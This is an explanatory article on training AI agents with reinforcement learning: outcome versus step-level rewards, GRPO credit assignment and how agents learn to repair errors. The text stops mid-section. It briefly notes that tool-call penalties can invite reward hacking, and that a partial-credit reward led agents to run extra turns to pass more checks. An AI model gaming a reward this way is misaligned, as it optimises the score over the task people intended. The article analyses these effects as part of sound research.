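# Outcome Rewards, Process Supervision and Error Recovery in AI Agents

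## Agents, errors and two kinds of feedback

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns. It acts through tools or an interface and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. People use agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse data. These tasks can take hundreds of actions, so mistakes are normal, and whether an agent finishes often depends on how it responds to them.

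Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned high rewards. Feedback can depend only on the final result or come at each step. Researchers disagree about which approach teaches an agent to repair its own mistakes. The choice also affects how much the people overseeing an agent can learn about how it behaves.

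### One task in four steps

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent how many March orders came to more than 100 euros. The agent has one tool, which runs queries on the shop's database. Its first query filters on a column called "amount", which does not exist, so the database returns an error message. The agent then requests the table's column names and finds one called "total". It reruns the query with that name, gets 214, and reports that number to the manager.

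Each of those four moves is a step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,518 agent runs, divides a step into a thought (the reasoning the model writes down), an action (here, the query) and an observation (what the environment returns). The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, or rollout. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) represents it as a sequence of actions and observations, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁ and so on, in which the agent chooses each action based on everything before it. The failed query therefore stays in the history even after the agent has fixed it, and the agent bases every later choice on that history.

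### Errors with and without a message

The missing column was easy to catch because the database returned an error. Suppose the database stores totals in cents. The corrected query would count orders above 100 cents and return, say, 1,902, with no error message. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to notice that 1,902 is nearly all of the month's orders and check the units.

Silent errors of this kind are harder to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in tool outputs. Agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible but wrong value in 59%.

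Studies define errors differently. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something (reading information does not), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads the task away from any path that could still solve it. The shop agent's first query was arguably not an error by this definition, since it changed nothing and used one step. Li and Cai instead have a second language model mark every step that contains an explicit error, and that model would probably mark the query.

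An agent recovers from an error when it resolves the error through its own later steps. The shop agent recovered at its third step, but it could still have failed the task, for instance by counting April's orders. An agent can also complete a task without resolving an error, if the error doesn't affect the result. For this reason, Li and Cai distinguish two measures. Their step recovery rate is the share of erroneous steps that the agent later corrects, and their complete recovery rate is the share of error-containing trajectories in which it corrects every error. Suppose one run has a single error, which the agent corrects, and another has four errors, of which it corrects three. The step recovery rate is 80% and the complete recovery rate is 50%. Rahman and colleagues instead count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite a mistake, so an agent that corrects nine errors but fails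 on a tenth has not recovered. Before comparing recovery figures from different studies, readers need to check which of these definitions each study uses.

### What repair is worth over twenty steps

An agent can become more reliable by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of an error, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. An agent that repairs none of its errors has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of success. If it repairs 60% of them, the chance of a fatal error falls to 2% per step and the chance of success rises to 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Halving the error rate to 2.5%, with no repairs, gives 0.975²⁰, or 60%.

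| Chance of an error per step | Share of errors repaired | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 36% |
| 2.5% | none | 60% |
| 5% | half | 60% |
| 5% | 60% | 67% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 82% |

With an error chance *e* and a repaired share *r*, the chance of success over *N* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ᴺ. Repairing half the errors therefore improves the chance of success exactly as much as making half as many, and the choice between them depends in practice on which one training can deliver. The share of errors an agent must repair to maintain its success rate rises quickly with the number of steps. Over 200 steps, the agent that repairs 60% of its errors succeeds less than 2% of the time, and it would have to repair 95% of them to get back to about 61%.

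The assumptions behind this calculation don't hold for real agents, because repairs use up steps and errors are not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model but not a confirmed law, and suggests that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of that increase may come from hard tasks, which produce clusters of errors whatever the agent does, a caveat that Wang and colleagues raise about this kind of observational evidence.

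Wang and colleagues also model runs in which an error does not immediately cause failure. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of returning to clean at each step, about 60% survive. They chose these parameters for illustration and did not measure them, but the model, unlike the 20-step sum, reflects the fact that an agent often has several steps to notice an error before the damage is permanent.

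### Grading the result or the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, and is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) write it as a reward of zero at every point except the last. In the shop, a program would compare the agent's answer with the true count, 214, and give 1 if they matched. It would give the same reward to an agent that had named the column correctly at the first attempt.

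Process supervision is feedback on individual steps. It can come from people, a model, a program, or an estimate of how likely the attempt is to succeed from that step on. Xi and colleagues describe the usual trade-off between process and outcome supervision. Outcome supervision needs only a correct answer to compare against, but its signal is sparse and doesn't show where the mistake occurred. Step scores do show this, but they require skilled annotation, and a model trained on people's judgements may reproduce their preferences where these differ from what is correct.

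An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole attempt by its result, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. An ORM may also produce a score after every step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an ORM of this kind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Its training labels recorded whether the attempt eventually reached the right answer, while the labels for their PRM recorded whether the steps so far were correct.

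To update a model, training methods convert the reward into an advantage, a signed number that determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of an action. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage as the expected return after taking a particular action in a given state, minus the average return from that state. The older standard method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), estimates that average with a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained.

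Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second model. It samples a group of *G* attempts at the same task, scores each one, and uses the group's average as the baseline. The advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

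Suppose eight attempts at the shop's question produce two correct answers and six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Under an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so the query that failed and the query that repaired it would both get +1.73.

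If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is zero. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, conventions for computing the standard deviation also vary, which slightly changes the values above.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks where most attempts have the same outcome, because a small standard deviation makes the advantage larger. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but that would weaken the signal from tasks that a model almost always fails and has just solved.

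*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that replaces the outcome reward with a PRM's score for each step. This version normalises the scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

### The first comparisons, on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. In the outcome-based approach, the model generated many solutions and trained on those with the right final answer, over several rounds. In the process-based approach, it learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

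The outcome-trained and process-trained models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, when each took the most common answer among 96 samples. Their reasoning differed more. When the final answer was correct, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions still contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. In a problem about face masks, for example, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total. The reasoning figures are noisy because they come from only 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed.

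However, the ORM and the PRM performed about equally when Uesato and colleagues started from the model trained on human solutions and applied reinforcement learning with a reward model. Final answers were wrong 12.7% of the time with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM, and 3.4% and 3.8% of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels, its predictions agreed with the step labels more often than with the outcome labels (85% against 77%). It had apparently learned to check the reasoning, perhaps because that was easier than computing the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

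*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, studied the same question with a stronger model, harder problems and 800,000 human labels on individual steps. It compared the reward models by best-of-*N* selection. A fixed model writes *N* solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks the answer. The solutions picked by the PRM were correct for 78.2% of the problems in a 500-problem test set, and its lead over the ORM widened as *N* grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

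The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, which could have explained the gap. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, with their large PRM providing the labels in place of humans. Process supervision did better with every amount of data. This is good evidence that step labels produce better reward models for mathematical solutions than outcome labels do. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, leaves open how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

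Neither study tested a model in the shop agent's situation. A model writing out a solution can correct its own mistakes, but it doesn't face failed tool calls or changes in outside state while it works.

The labels also gave no credit for correcting a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then marked that step and every later step as incorrect, including any that corrected the mistake. Lightman and colleagues supervised only up to the first wrong step. Their PRM scored a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, so a single step rated 0.1 capped the total at 0.1, however good the later steps were.

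Best-of-*N* selection does not require recovery either. With hundreds of finished solutions to choose from, the judge can pick one that never went wrong. An agent that has made a failed call and already altered a database halfway through a task has to continue from that state. Lightman and colleagues also deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment could not show how step rewards would change its behaviour after a mistake.

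## How one final reward is shared among mistakes and repairs

Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the shop agent makes eight attempts to count the March orders, and five pass. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each step of a passing attempt gets about +0.77 and each step of a failing attempt gets about −1.29.

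The query on the missing column gets +0.77 in a passing attempt. In one failing attempt, the agent also starts with that query, corrects it, and then counts April's orders by accident. The correction gets −1.29, the same as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The return from any point in the attempt equals the final reward, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from it each time. A single attempt therefore gives no information about which of its steps mattered.

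Several research groups have drawn the stronger conclusion that outcome rewards teach agents to tolerate mistakes and discourage repairing them. The theory behind GRPO supports only part of this conclusion.

### When tool calls lose more credit than they gain

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a training run that went wrong, in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems using Python. The model's validation accuracy peaked at 39% at step 200 and fell to 27% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The trained model used Python about as often as before, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from an average of 69% over the first 200 steps to 48% over the rest. Failing attempts also grew longer, from an average of 1.1 tool calls to 2.0, while passing attempts stayed near 1.1.

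The run used a multi-turn variant, MT-GRPO, which counts each attempt's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. Long attempts therefore weigh more. The paper's Proposition 3.1 gives the total credit that all tool-call tokens in a group receive:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of turns in the group, *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ is the standard deviation of the turn-weighted rewards. The terms m̄⁺ and m̄⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in passing and failing attempts. The fraction in front is always positive, so the total is negative exactly when failing attempts average more tool-call tokens per turn than passing attempts.

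Suppose the shop agent's five passing attempts take two turns each and its three failing attempts take four. With 10 passing turns and 12 failing ones, the mean reward falls to 0.45 and the advantages become +1.10 and −0.91. If passing attempts contain 30 tool tokens per turn and failing attempts contain 50, the advantages summed over tool tokens are about +329 for passing attempts (300 tokens at +1.10) and −548 for failing ones (600 tokens at −0.91). The total is −219, although most attempts passed.

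In the failed training run, this gap between failing and passing attempts averaged 24 tokens per turn in the first 200 steps and 122 in the rest. Total tool credit was negative in 404 of 500 batches.

Length also matters because MT-GRPO averages its updates over tokens, so an attempt with twice as many tokens has twice the influence. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* recalculates the credit as if every attempt had equal influence. Over the last 300 steps, the average credit was +0.023 with equal influence and −0.017 with token averaging. Token averaging turned positive credit negative in 368 of the 500 batches and negative credit positive in five.

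### Retries after a failed call

Failing attempts are long partly because the model keeps trying. It called the tool again in the next turn 89% of the time when its first call failed, compared with 12% when the first call succeeded. The median amount of text after the first call was 2,048 tokens when that call failed and 107 when it succeeded.

In all six settings the paper compares, retries were also more common in attempts that failed. For the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the retry rates were 61% in failing attempts and 36% in passing ones. For a smaller model on WebShop, a simulated online store, they were 85% and 78%. A hard problem produces both broken code and wrong answers, so these differences don't show that retrying causes failure.

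An appendix works out what happens to *recovery calls*, which the paper defines as tool calls in the turn directly after a failed execution, whether or not they fix anything. If failing attempt *i* contains *rᵢ* tokens in such calls, the credit for recovery calls in all failing attempts is

$$C_{\text{rec}}^{-} = -\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{M^{+}}{M^{-}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{failing}} r_i$$

where *M*⁺ and *M*⁻ are the numbers of turns in passing and failing attempts. The sum is negative whenever a failing attempt contains a recovery call. In the shop example, every token of such a call gets −0.91, even if the call works perfectly and the agent goes wrong only in its last turn.

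The formula covers only failing attempts, but recovery calls in passing attempts get positive credit. The total credit for recovery calls therefore depends, as in Proposition 3.1, on whether passing or failing attempts contain more recovery tokens per turn. The higher retry rates suggest that failing attempts usually contain more.

### Two corrections to the credit

The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), keeps the final reward and adds three components.

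- Advantage Projection computes the average advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it raises all of these tokens equally until the average reaches zero. In the shop example the average is −0.24, so tool tokens in failing attempts move from −0.91 to −0.67.
- Decision Contrast compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered directly. It then adjusts the tokens that open a tool call or an answer, in favour of whichever did better on that problem.
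- Supervised Replay stores tool calls from passing attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context.

| Model and test | MT-GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six mathematics benchmarks | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, same benchmarks | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same benchmarks | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, same benchmarks | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop success rate | 56.8% | 67.2% |

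The gains are consistent, but the mathematics runs use a single training seed, and the largest model has 7 billion parameters. The results also don't establish what caused the gains. With the smallest Qwen model, removing any one component of the method reduced performance by about 3 points. Replay trains the model to imitate successful calls, which could help whether or not negative credit caused the harm. Only Advantage Projection acts directly on the negative total, and it accounts for no more of the gain than replay does.

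*TAPO* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) corrects the credit given to each tool call. Its agents answer questions about images using image search, text search and a zoom tool. Two attempts at the same question often make the same search but reach different answers, so the search gets positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in the other. At a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the tool calls in failing attempts had a match in a successful attempt at the same question. Dong and colleagues call the negative credit on such calls "credit misassignment".

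TAPO looks for these matches within the current batch and gives back part of the credit:

$$A \leftarrow \min\left(A_{\text{fail}} + \beta \times \text{similarity} \times \text{support} \times A_{\text{success}},\; 0\right)$$

Support is the share of successful attempts that contain a matching call, and β sets the strength of the correction. For example, a call in a failing attempt might have an advantage of −1.29 and a similarity of 0.9 to calls in four of the five passing attempts. If β is 1, the correction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.77, or about 0.56, which raises the advantage to −0.73. The correction can raise the advantage of a call in a failing attempt to zero, but no higher.

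The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 62.5 to 65.2 when Dong and colleagues added TAPO to SAPO, another group-based training method. The matching took 0.06% of the training time. It relies on the assumption that a call's arguments largely determine its value. This is plausible for a web search but less so for a repair, whose value depends on what went wrong beforehand. If a query failed because a table was missing, for example, rerunning it is useful only after the agent has restored the table.

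### Mistakes inside correct attempts

Outcome rewards can also leave mistakes in place. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python. Under plain GRPO, the share of tool calls that produced errors in correctly answered attempts fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They conclude that the reward leads the model to treat such errors as acceptable, which makes its attempts longer and training more expensive.

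They decided against penalising failed tool calls because penalties need careful tuning, invite reward hacking, and can discourage a model from exploring early in training. An experiment with a different filter supports their caution. Accuracy fell when they favoured correct attempts without repeated text, because the filter counted legitimate checks, such as a second tool call with different inputs, as repetition.

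Their solution, Resample on Correct, leaves the reward unchanged but changes which attempts the model learns from. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and training uses 16. The method keeps a random half of the failing attempts, so the model still sees many kinds of failure. It also keeps half of the passing attempts, but is more likely to keep those with few tool errors and clean formatting. In the shop, a passing attempt with one faulty query among three tool calls has an error ratio of 1/3, and would be kept less often than one with no errors.

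The tool-error share in correct attempts then kept falling. Throughout a 300-step comparison, resampling gave higher accuracy than plain GRPO with tools, and it also led to shorter answers. However, it generated twice as many attempts per problem, so cleaner data was not the only difference. Resampling should make mistakes rarer, but it tends to discard successful attempts in which the agent made a mistake and repaired it, so the model gets fewer examples of successful repair.

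### Why a repair can gain from negative credit

Training changes the probabilities of all the options at once, so it is misleading to treat the advantage of a single step as the effect of training on that step, as the discussion so far has done.

GRPO is a form of REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts each action's probability in proportion to the reward that followed. Subtracting a baseline such as the group mean makes the updates less noisy. Both Shen and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues give the standard proof that it does not change the average update. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*, and let *b* be any baseline fixed before it chooses:

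$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so a push that is equal for every option cancels out. Only the differences between options matter.

Suppose the agent passes a task 60% of the time, so the baseline is 0.6. One of its mistakes leads to an error state with two options. Two times in three, the agent chooses a good repair, which leads to a pass 40% of the time. One time in three, it chooses a useless retry, which leads to a pass 10% of the time. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the average coefficients are both negative: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for the repair and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for the retry.

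The model computes the two probabilities from raw scores called logits. The update changes the repair's logit by the coefficient times 1 − 2/3 when the agent chooses the repair, and by the coefficient times −2/3 when it chooses the retry.

| Choice | How often | Coefficient | Change in the repair's logit | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 2/3 | −0.2 | −0.2 × 1/3 = −0.067 | −0.044 |
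| Useless retry | 1/3 | −0.5 | −0.5 × −2/3 = +0.333 | +0.111 |
| Total | | | | +0.067 |

On average, training makes the repair more likely, because it pushes the retry down harder than the repair. A perfect step-by-step baseline would give the same average change of +0.067. That baseline would be 0.3 here, because the agent passes 30% of the time from this error state, so the true advantages are +0.1 for the repair and −0.2 for the retry.

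The calculation answers several objections about effects that don't change the average update. Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO becomes biased over many turns because it subtracts the value of the starting point when it should subtract the value of the current state. In the example, this makes both coefficients 0.3 too low. By their own proof, however, the shift drops out of the average update, because it is the same for both options and already fixed when the agent chooses. *RTPO* (2026) warns that the effects of earlier turns can reverse the intended direction of an update. This can happen in a single update, but those effects cancel in the same way over many updates.

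Negative total credit, as in Proposition 3.1, doesn't show that a good repair becomes less likely either. In the example's error state, the average coefficient is −0.3, yet the good repair still gains probability. Negative total credit is therefore not enough to explain the measured decline in working tool calls during the failed run.

Opposite credit for identical calls is also not necessarily a fault. If all eight of the shop agent's attempts make the same search, the search's total credit is 5 × 0.77 − 3 × 1.29, or about zero. Dong and colleagues describe such updates as contradictory and self-cancelling, but zero is correct here because a search that every attempt makes cannot explain why some passed and others failed. If all five passing attempts make the search and only one failing attempt does, its total credit is about +2.6.

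The same reasoning applies to mistakes in successful runs. Suppose the agent always notices a wrong column name and fixes it, so that right and wrong names lead to a pass equally often. The average update is then zero, so on average the reward makes the mistake neither more nor less likely. This may be why tool errors levelled off in the *rStar2-Agent* runs. The remaining errors may have been those that seldom caused a wrong answer.

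### What the theory leaves standing

The cancellation holds only on average, but real training uses a limited number of attempts. In the example, 40% of visits to the error state end with the agent choosing the good repair and failing anyway, which lowers the repair's logit. The useless retry also sometimes passes, which brings the share of updates that push the wrong way to 43%. The average push of +0.067 reaches twice its standard error only after about 60 visits. With a baseline of 0.3, the true value of the error state, 30 visits would be enough. Credit that accounts for the current state can therefore halve the experience an agent needs without changing the average update.

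Other turns also add noise to the update. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the variance of the total update grows in proportion to the number of actions that share one final reward, and agent tasks often run for 10 to 100 turns or more. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) highlights routine turns, which add variance but no expected signal. If only one turn of an attempt offers a real choice between repairs, the update still includes noise from all the others.

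Small groups make this worse. With eight attempts at a task that the agent passes 60% of the time, the group mean typically differs from the true rate by about 0.17. The mean also includes each attempt's own reward, which shrinks the average update by an eighth without changing its direction. If only one attempt in eight reaches a given error state, 60 visits to it take 480 attempts, plus any in groups where all attempts pass or all fail, since those groups contribute nothing.

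The average push also depends on how often the agent already chooses the repair. If it chose the good repair 1% of the time, the push would fall from 0.067 to about 0.003. A repair that the agent never tries gets no push.

Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias by weighting tasks unevenly. The bias is limited because, with pass-or-fail rewards, the division does not change the average direction of the update within a task.

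Length is more of a problem because an agent can change the weights by retrying, which makes the attempt longer. The original GRPO formula averages the update over each attempt's tokens separately, so each token in a long failing attempt is penalized less than each token in a short one. An agent can therefore dilute the penalty for a mistake by writing more. MT-GRPO's turn-weighted mean has a related defect, since an attempt with more turns shifts the baseline for the whole group.

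Token averaging comes closest to the theory. The policy-gradient formula counts each action once, so a long attempt should have more total influence. The equal-influence calculation in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* is therefore not a neutral standard, and the 368 batches that changed sign don't show that token averaging is at fault. The paper also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the divisions by response length and standard deviation. On the smallest Qwen model, it scored 29.0%, compared with 28.6% for MT-GRPO and 33.2% for TACA. If the comparison holds beyond one run, the biases from these two divisions explain little of TACA's gain.

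The remaining objection is that a language model uses the same parameters in every state, while the example treats the two logits as if they belonged to this error state alone. Suppose retrying a call unchanged works after a network timeout but fails after a wrong column name, and timeouts are far more common. An update that strengthens retrying in general may raise the overall pass rate while making the agent worse at correcting column names. The theory guarantees that the average update points towards more passes overall, but some sound repairs may still become less likely.

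TACA and TAPO can help reduce noise, but both introduce bias. The credit they add depends on the action, so it does not cancel as a baseline does. TAPO adds credit to calls that also occur in successes, where they have already earned some. Advantage Projection raises tool calls but not direct answers, which biases the agent towards using tools even when they don't help. Their benchmark gains suggest that reducing noise was worth the added bias on those tasks.

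### The step rewards hidden in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, question whether GRPO treats all steps of an attempt alike. When several attempts in a group begin with exactly the same tokens, the update to those shared tokens is the sum of the updates from each of these attempts. They prove that GRPO with an outcome reward is therefore equivalent to a method that scores each shared stretch by the average reward of the attempts that continue from it. The proof assumes that each batch of attempts is used for only one update and that every token counts equally.

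Suppose three of the shop agent's eight attempts open with an identical faulty query, and only one repairs it and passes. The shared query has an implicit score of 1/3, below the group mean of 0.625, so its effective advantage is (0.333 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about −0.60. The passing attempt contributes +0.77 to the query, but the two failing ones outweigh it. The successful repair comes after the attempts have diverged, so it keeps its +0.77, and training discourages the faulty query while reinforcing the repair without any step labels.

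Sullivan and Koller regard a similar pattern as a defect. In their example, a highly rewarded attempt shares its opening with worse ones, so most of its tokens get a negative advantage and training makes the good attempt less likely. This is arguably correct for recovery, since an opening that usually leads to failure may well contain the mistake. Their modification, λ-GRPO, adjusts for how many attempts share each stretch of tokens. It outperformed standard GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and trained about twice as fast.

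The equivalence adds no new information, and it matters only where attempts overlap. Sullivan and Koller found that overlaps were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, in groups of 6 and of 36. For an agent, the shared stretch must include the tool outputs as well as the model's words. Two attempts may share their first query, but they are likely to have diverged by the thirtieth turn. If one of them then runs into an error, no other attempt in the group starts from the same error state, so the only signal for the repair is the final grade of its own attempt.

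## When a pass-or-fail reward carries enough information

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same grade. Suppose the agent passes a task with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts. All of them pass with probability *p*ᴳ and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ, so the chance that the group has no contrast is

$$P(\text{no contrast}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

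| Pass rate on the task | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The grade itself is also most informative in the middle of this range. When an agent nearly always fails a task, another fail adds little information. Each grade carries an average of 0.29 bits of information at a pass rate of 5%, and one bit at 50%.

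The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it on an average over many tasks can be misleading. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, and graded the fixes with each project's own tests. Before training, 31.3% of the model's attempts passed. If every bug had the same pass rate, four attempts per bug would have solved about 78% of the bugs. The model solved only 43.8%, and on those it passed about 71% of its attempts. A pool like this produces far more groups without contrast than its average pass rate suggests.

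Pu and colleagues recommend larger groups for hard tasks. At a pass rate of 5%, going from 8 attempts to 32 raises the chance that a group contains both passes and failures from 34% to 81%. Much of this benefit comes from the extra attempts rather than the larger group. Thirty-two attempts contain 1.6 passes on average whether they form one group or four groups of eight, and nearly every pass shares its group with failures. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update per attempt is also almost the same (31/32 of its full size with one group, 7/8 with four).

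Group size does affect the noise. A lone pass among *G* attempts gets an advantage of √(*G* − 1), which is *G* − 1 times the size of each failure's, so a single lucky attempt can dominate the update. At a 5% pass rate, 83% of mixed groups of eight (those with both passes and failures) contain only one pass, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32.

### When a final grade can teach a repair

A group can have plenty of contrast and still teach nothing about repair. Let *m* be the chance that an attempt reaches a particular error state, and *q* the chance that the agent then chooses the repair over a useless retry. Let *a* and *b* be the pass rates after the repair and after the retry. The earlier calculation with two options then generalises to an average push towards the repair, per attempt, of

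$$m \, q(1-q) \, (a-b)$$

In that example, *q* was 2/3, *a* was 0.4 and *b* was 0.1, which gives a push of 0.067 per visit to the error state. If only one attempt in eight reaches that state, the push per attempt is about 0.008.

The push is zero if any factor is zero. An agent can therefore learn to repair an error from a final grade only if it makes the error, repairs it sometimes but not always, and passes more often when it repairs it.

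The shop database that stores totals in cents shows how this can fail. Suppose the database also has a column in euros, and the agent picks that column half the time. When the agent picks the column in cents, it never checks the units. It passes 50% of its attempts, so over 99% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, and training will teach it to pick the euro column. But it won't learn to check units, because none of its attempts include such a check.

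Rare repairs are nearly as hard to learn. If one attempt in eight reaches the error and the agent repairs it one time in ten, only about 10% of groups of eight attempts contain a repair. With groups of 32, the share rises to 33%.

A repair also leaves the grade unchanged, so *a* equals *b*, if the agent always fails at a later step or if the error never affected the answer. As training makes the agent better at avoiding an error, *m* falls, so the signal for repairing it weakens even if the agent still repairs it badly.

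### Runs that started with few passes

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench. The first run collapsed. Training stabilized over runs two to six, but the model did not learn, and Verma concluded that a model of this size could not solve bugs that involve a full repository. Verma then turned to on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model supplies a target for each token of the weaker model's own attempts. When a solve rate stays flat, Verma advises first checking whether the model can reach a solution at all.

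Model size alone can't explain this, because Pu and colleagues raised their smaller, newer model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That model already fixed many bugs before reinforcement learning began.

Developers can also make the final grade more detailed. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks kept out of training. With a binary reward, the model improved from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it never reached the 49.4% scored by a version given only supervised fine-tuning.

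They then switched to a reward based on the number of checks, *P*, that the finished work passes:

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

This is an outcome reward with partial credit, although Yang and colleagues call it a dense process reward. It depends only on the state at the end of the attempt, and the model receives it with its last token. Yang and colleagues base the reward on the number of checks passed rather than the share because their harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1.

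Partial credit can reward a repair even when the attempt fails. Suppose an agent fixes a broken build and then writes the wrong output file. Under a binary reward, the attempt gets zero with or without the fix. Under the count reward, the score rises by 0.1 if the fix lets two more checks pass.

| Reward | Starting model | Training tasks | Value model at the start | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
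| Pass or fail | Base, 43.8% | TMax-15k | Untrained | 47.2% |
| Checks passed / 20 | Fine-tuned, 49.4% | RST-38k | Trained in advance | 59.9% |
| Checks passed / 20 | Fine-tuned, 49.4% | T1-15k | Trained in advance | 64.0% |

The gains are large, but other things changed besides the reward. T1 uses PPO with one attempt per task, so its baseline comes from PPO's second model, the value model. In the binary run this model started untrained, and its predictions were so poor that for 30 of the 58 logged steps they increased the variance of the advantages instead of reducing it. That could explain the weak result even if the binary reward was not at fault. Yang and colleagues state that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from those of the data and the other changes.

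The count reward also gives an agent a reason to keep working just to pass a few more checks. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control. In the main run, it rose from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off.

### What the theory guarantees

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each attempt (outcome supervision) instead of the true reward of every step (process supervision). The paper assumes a fixed set of *n* logged attempts, each *H* steps long.

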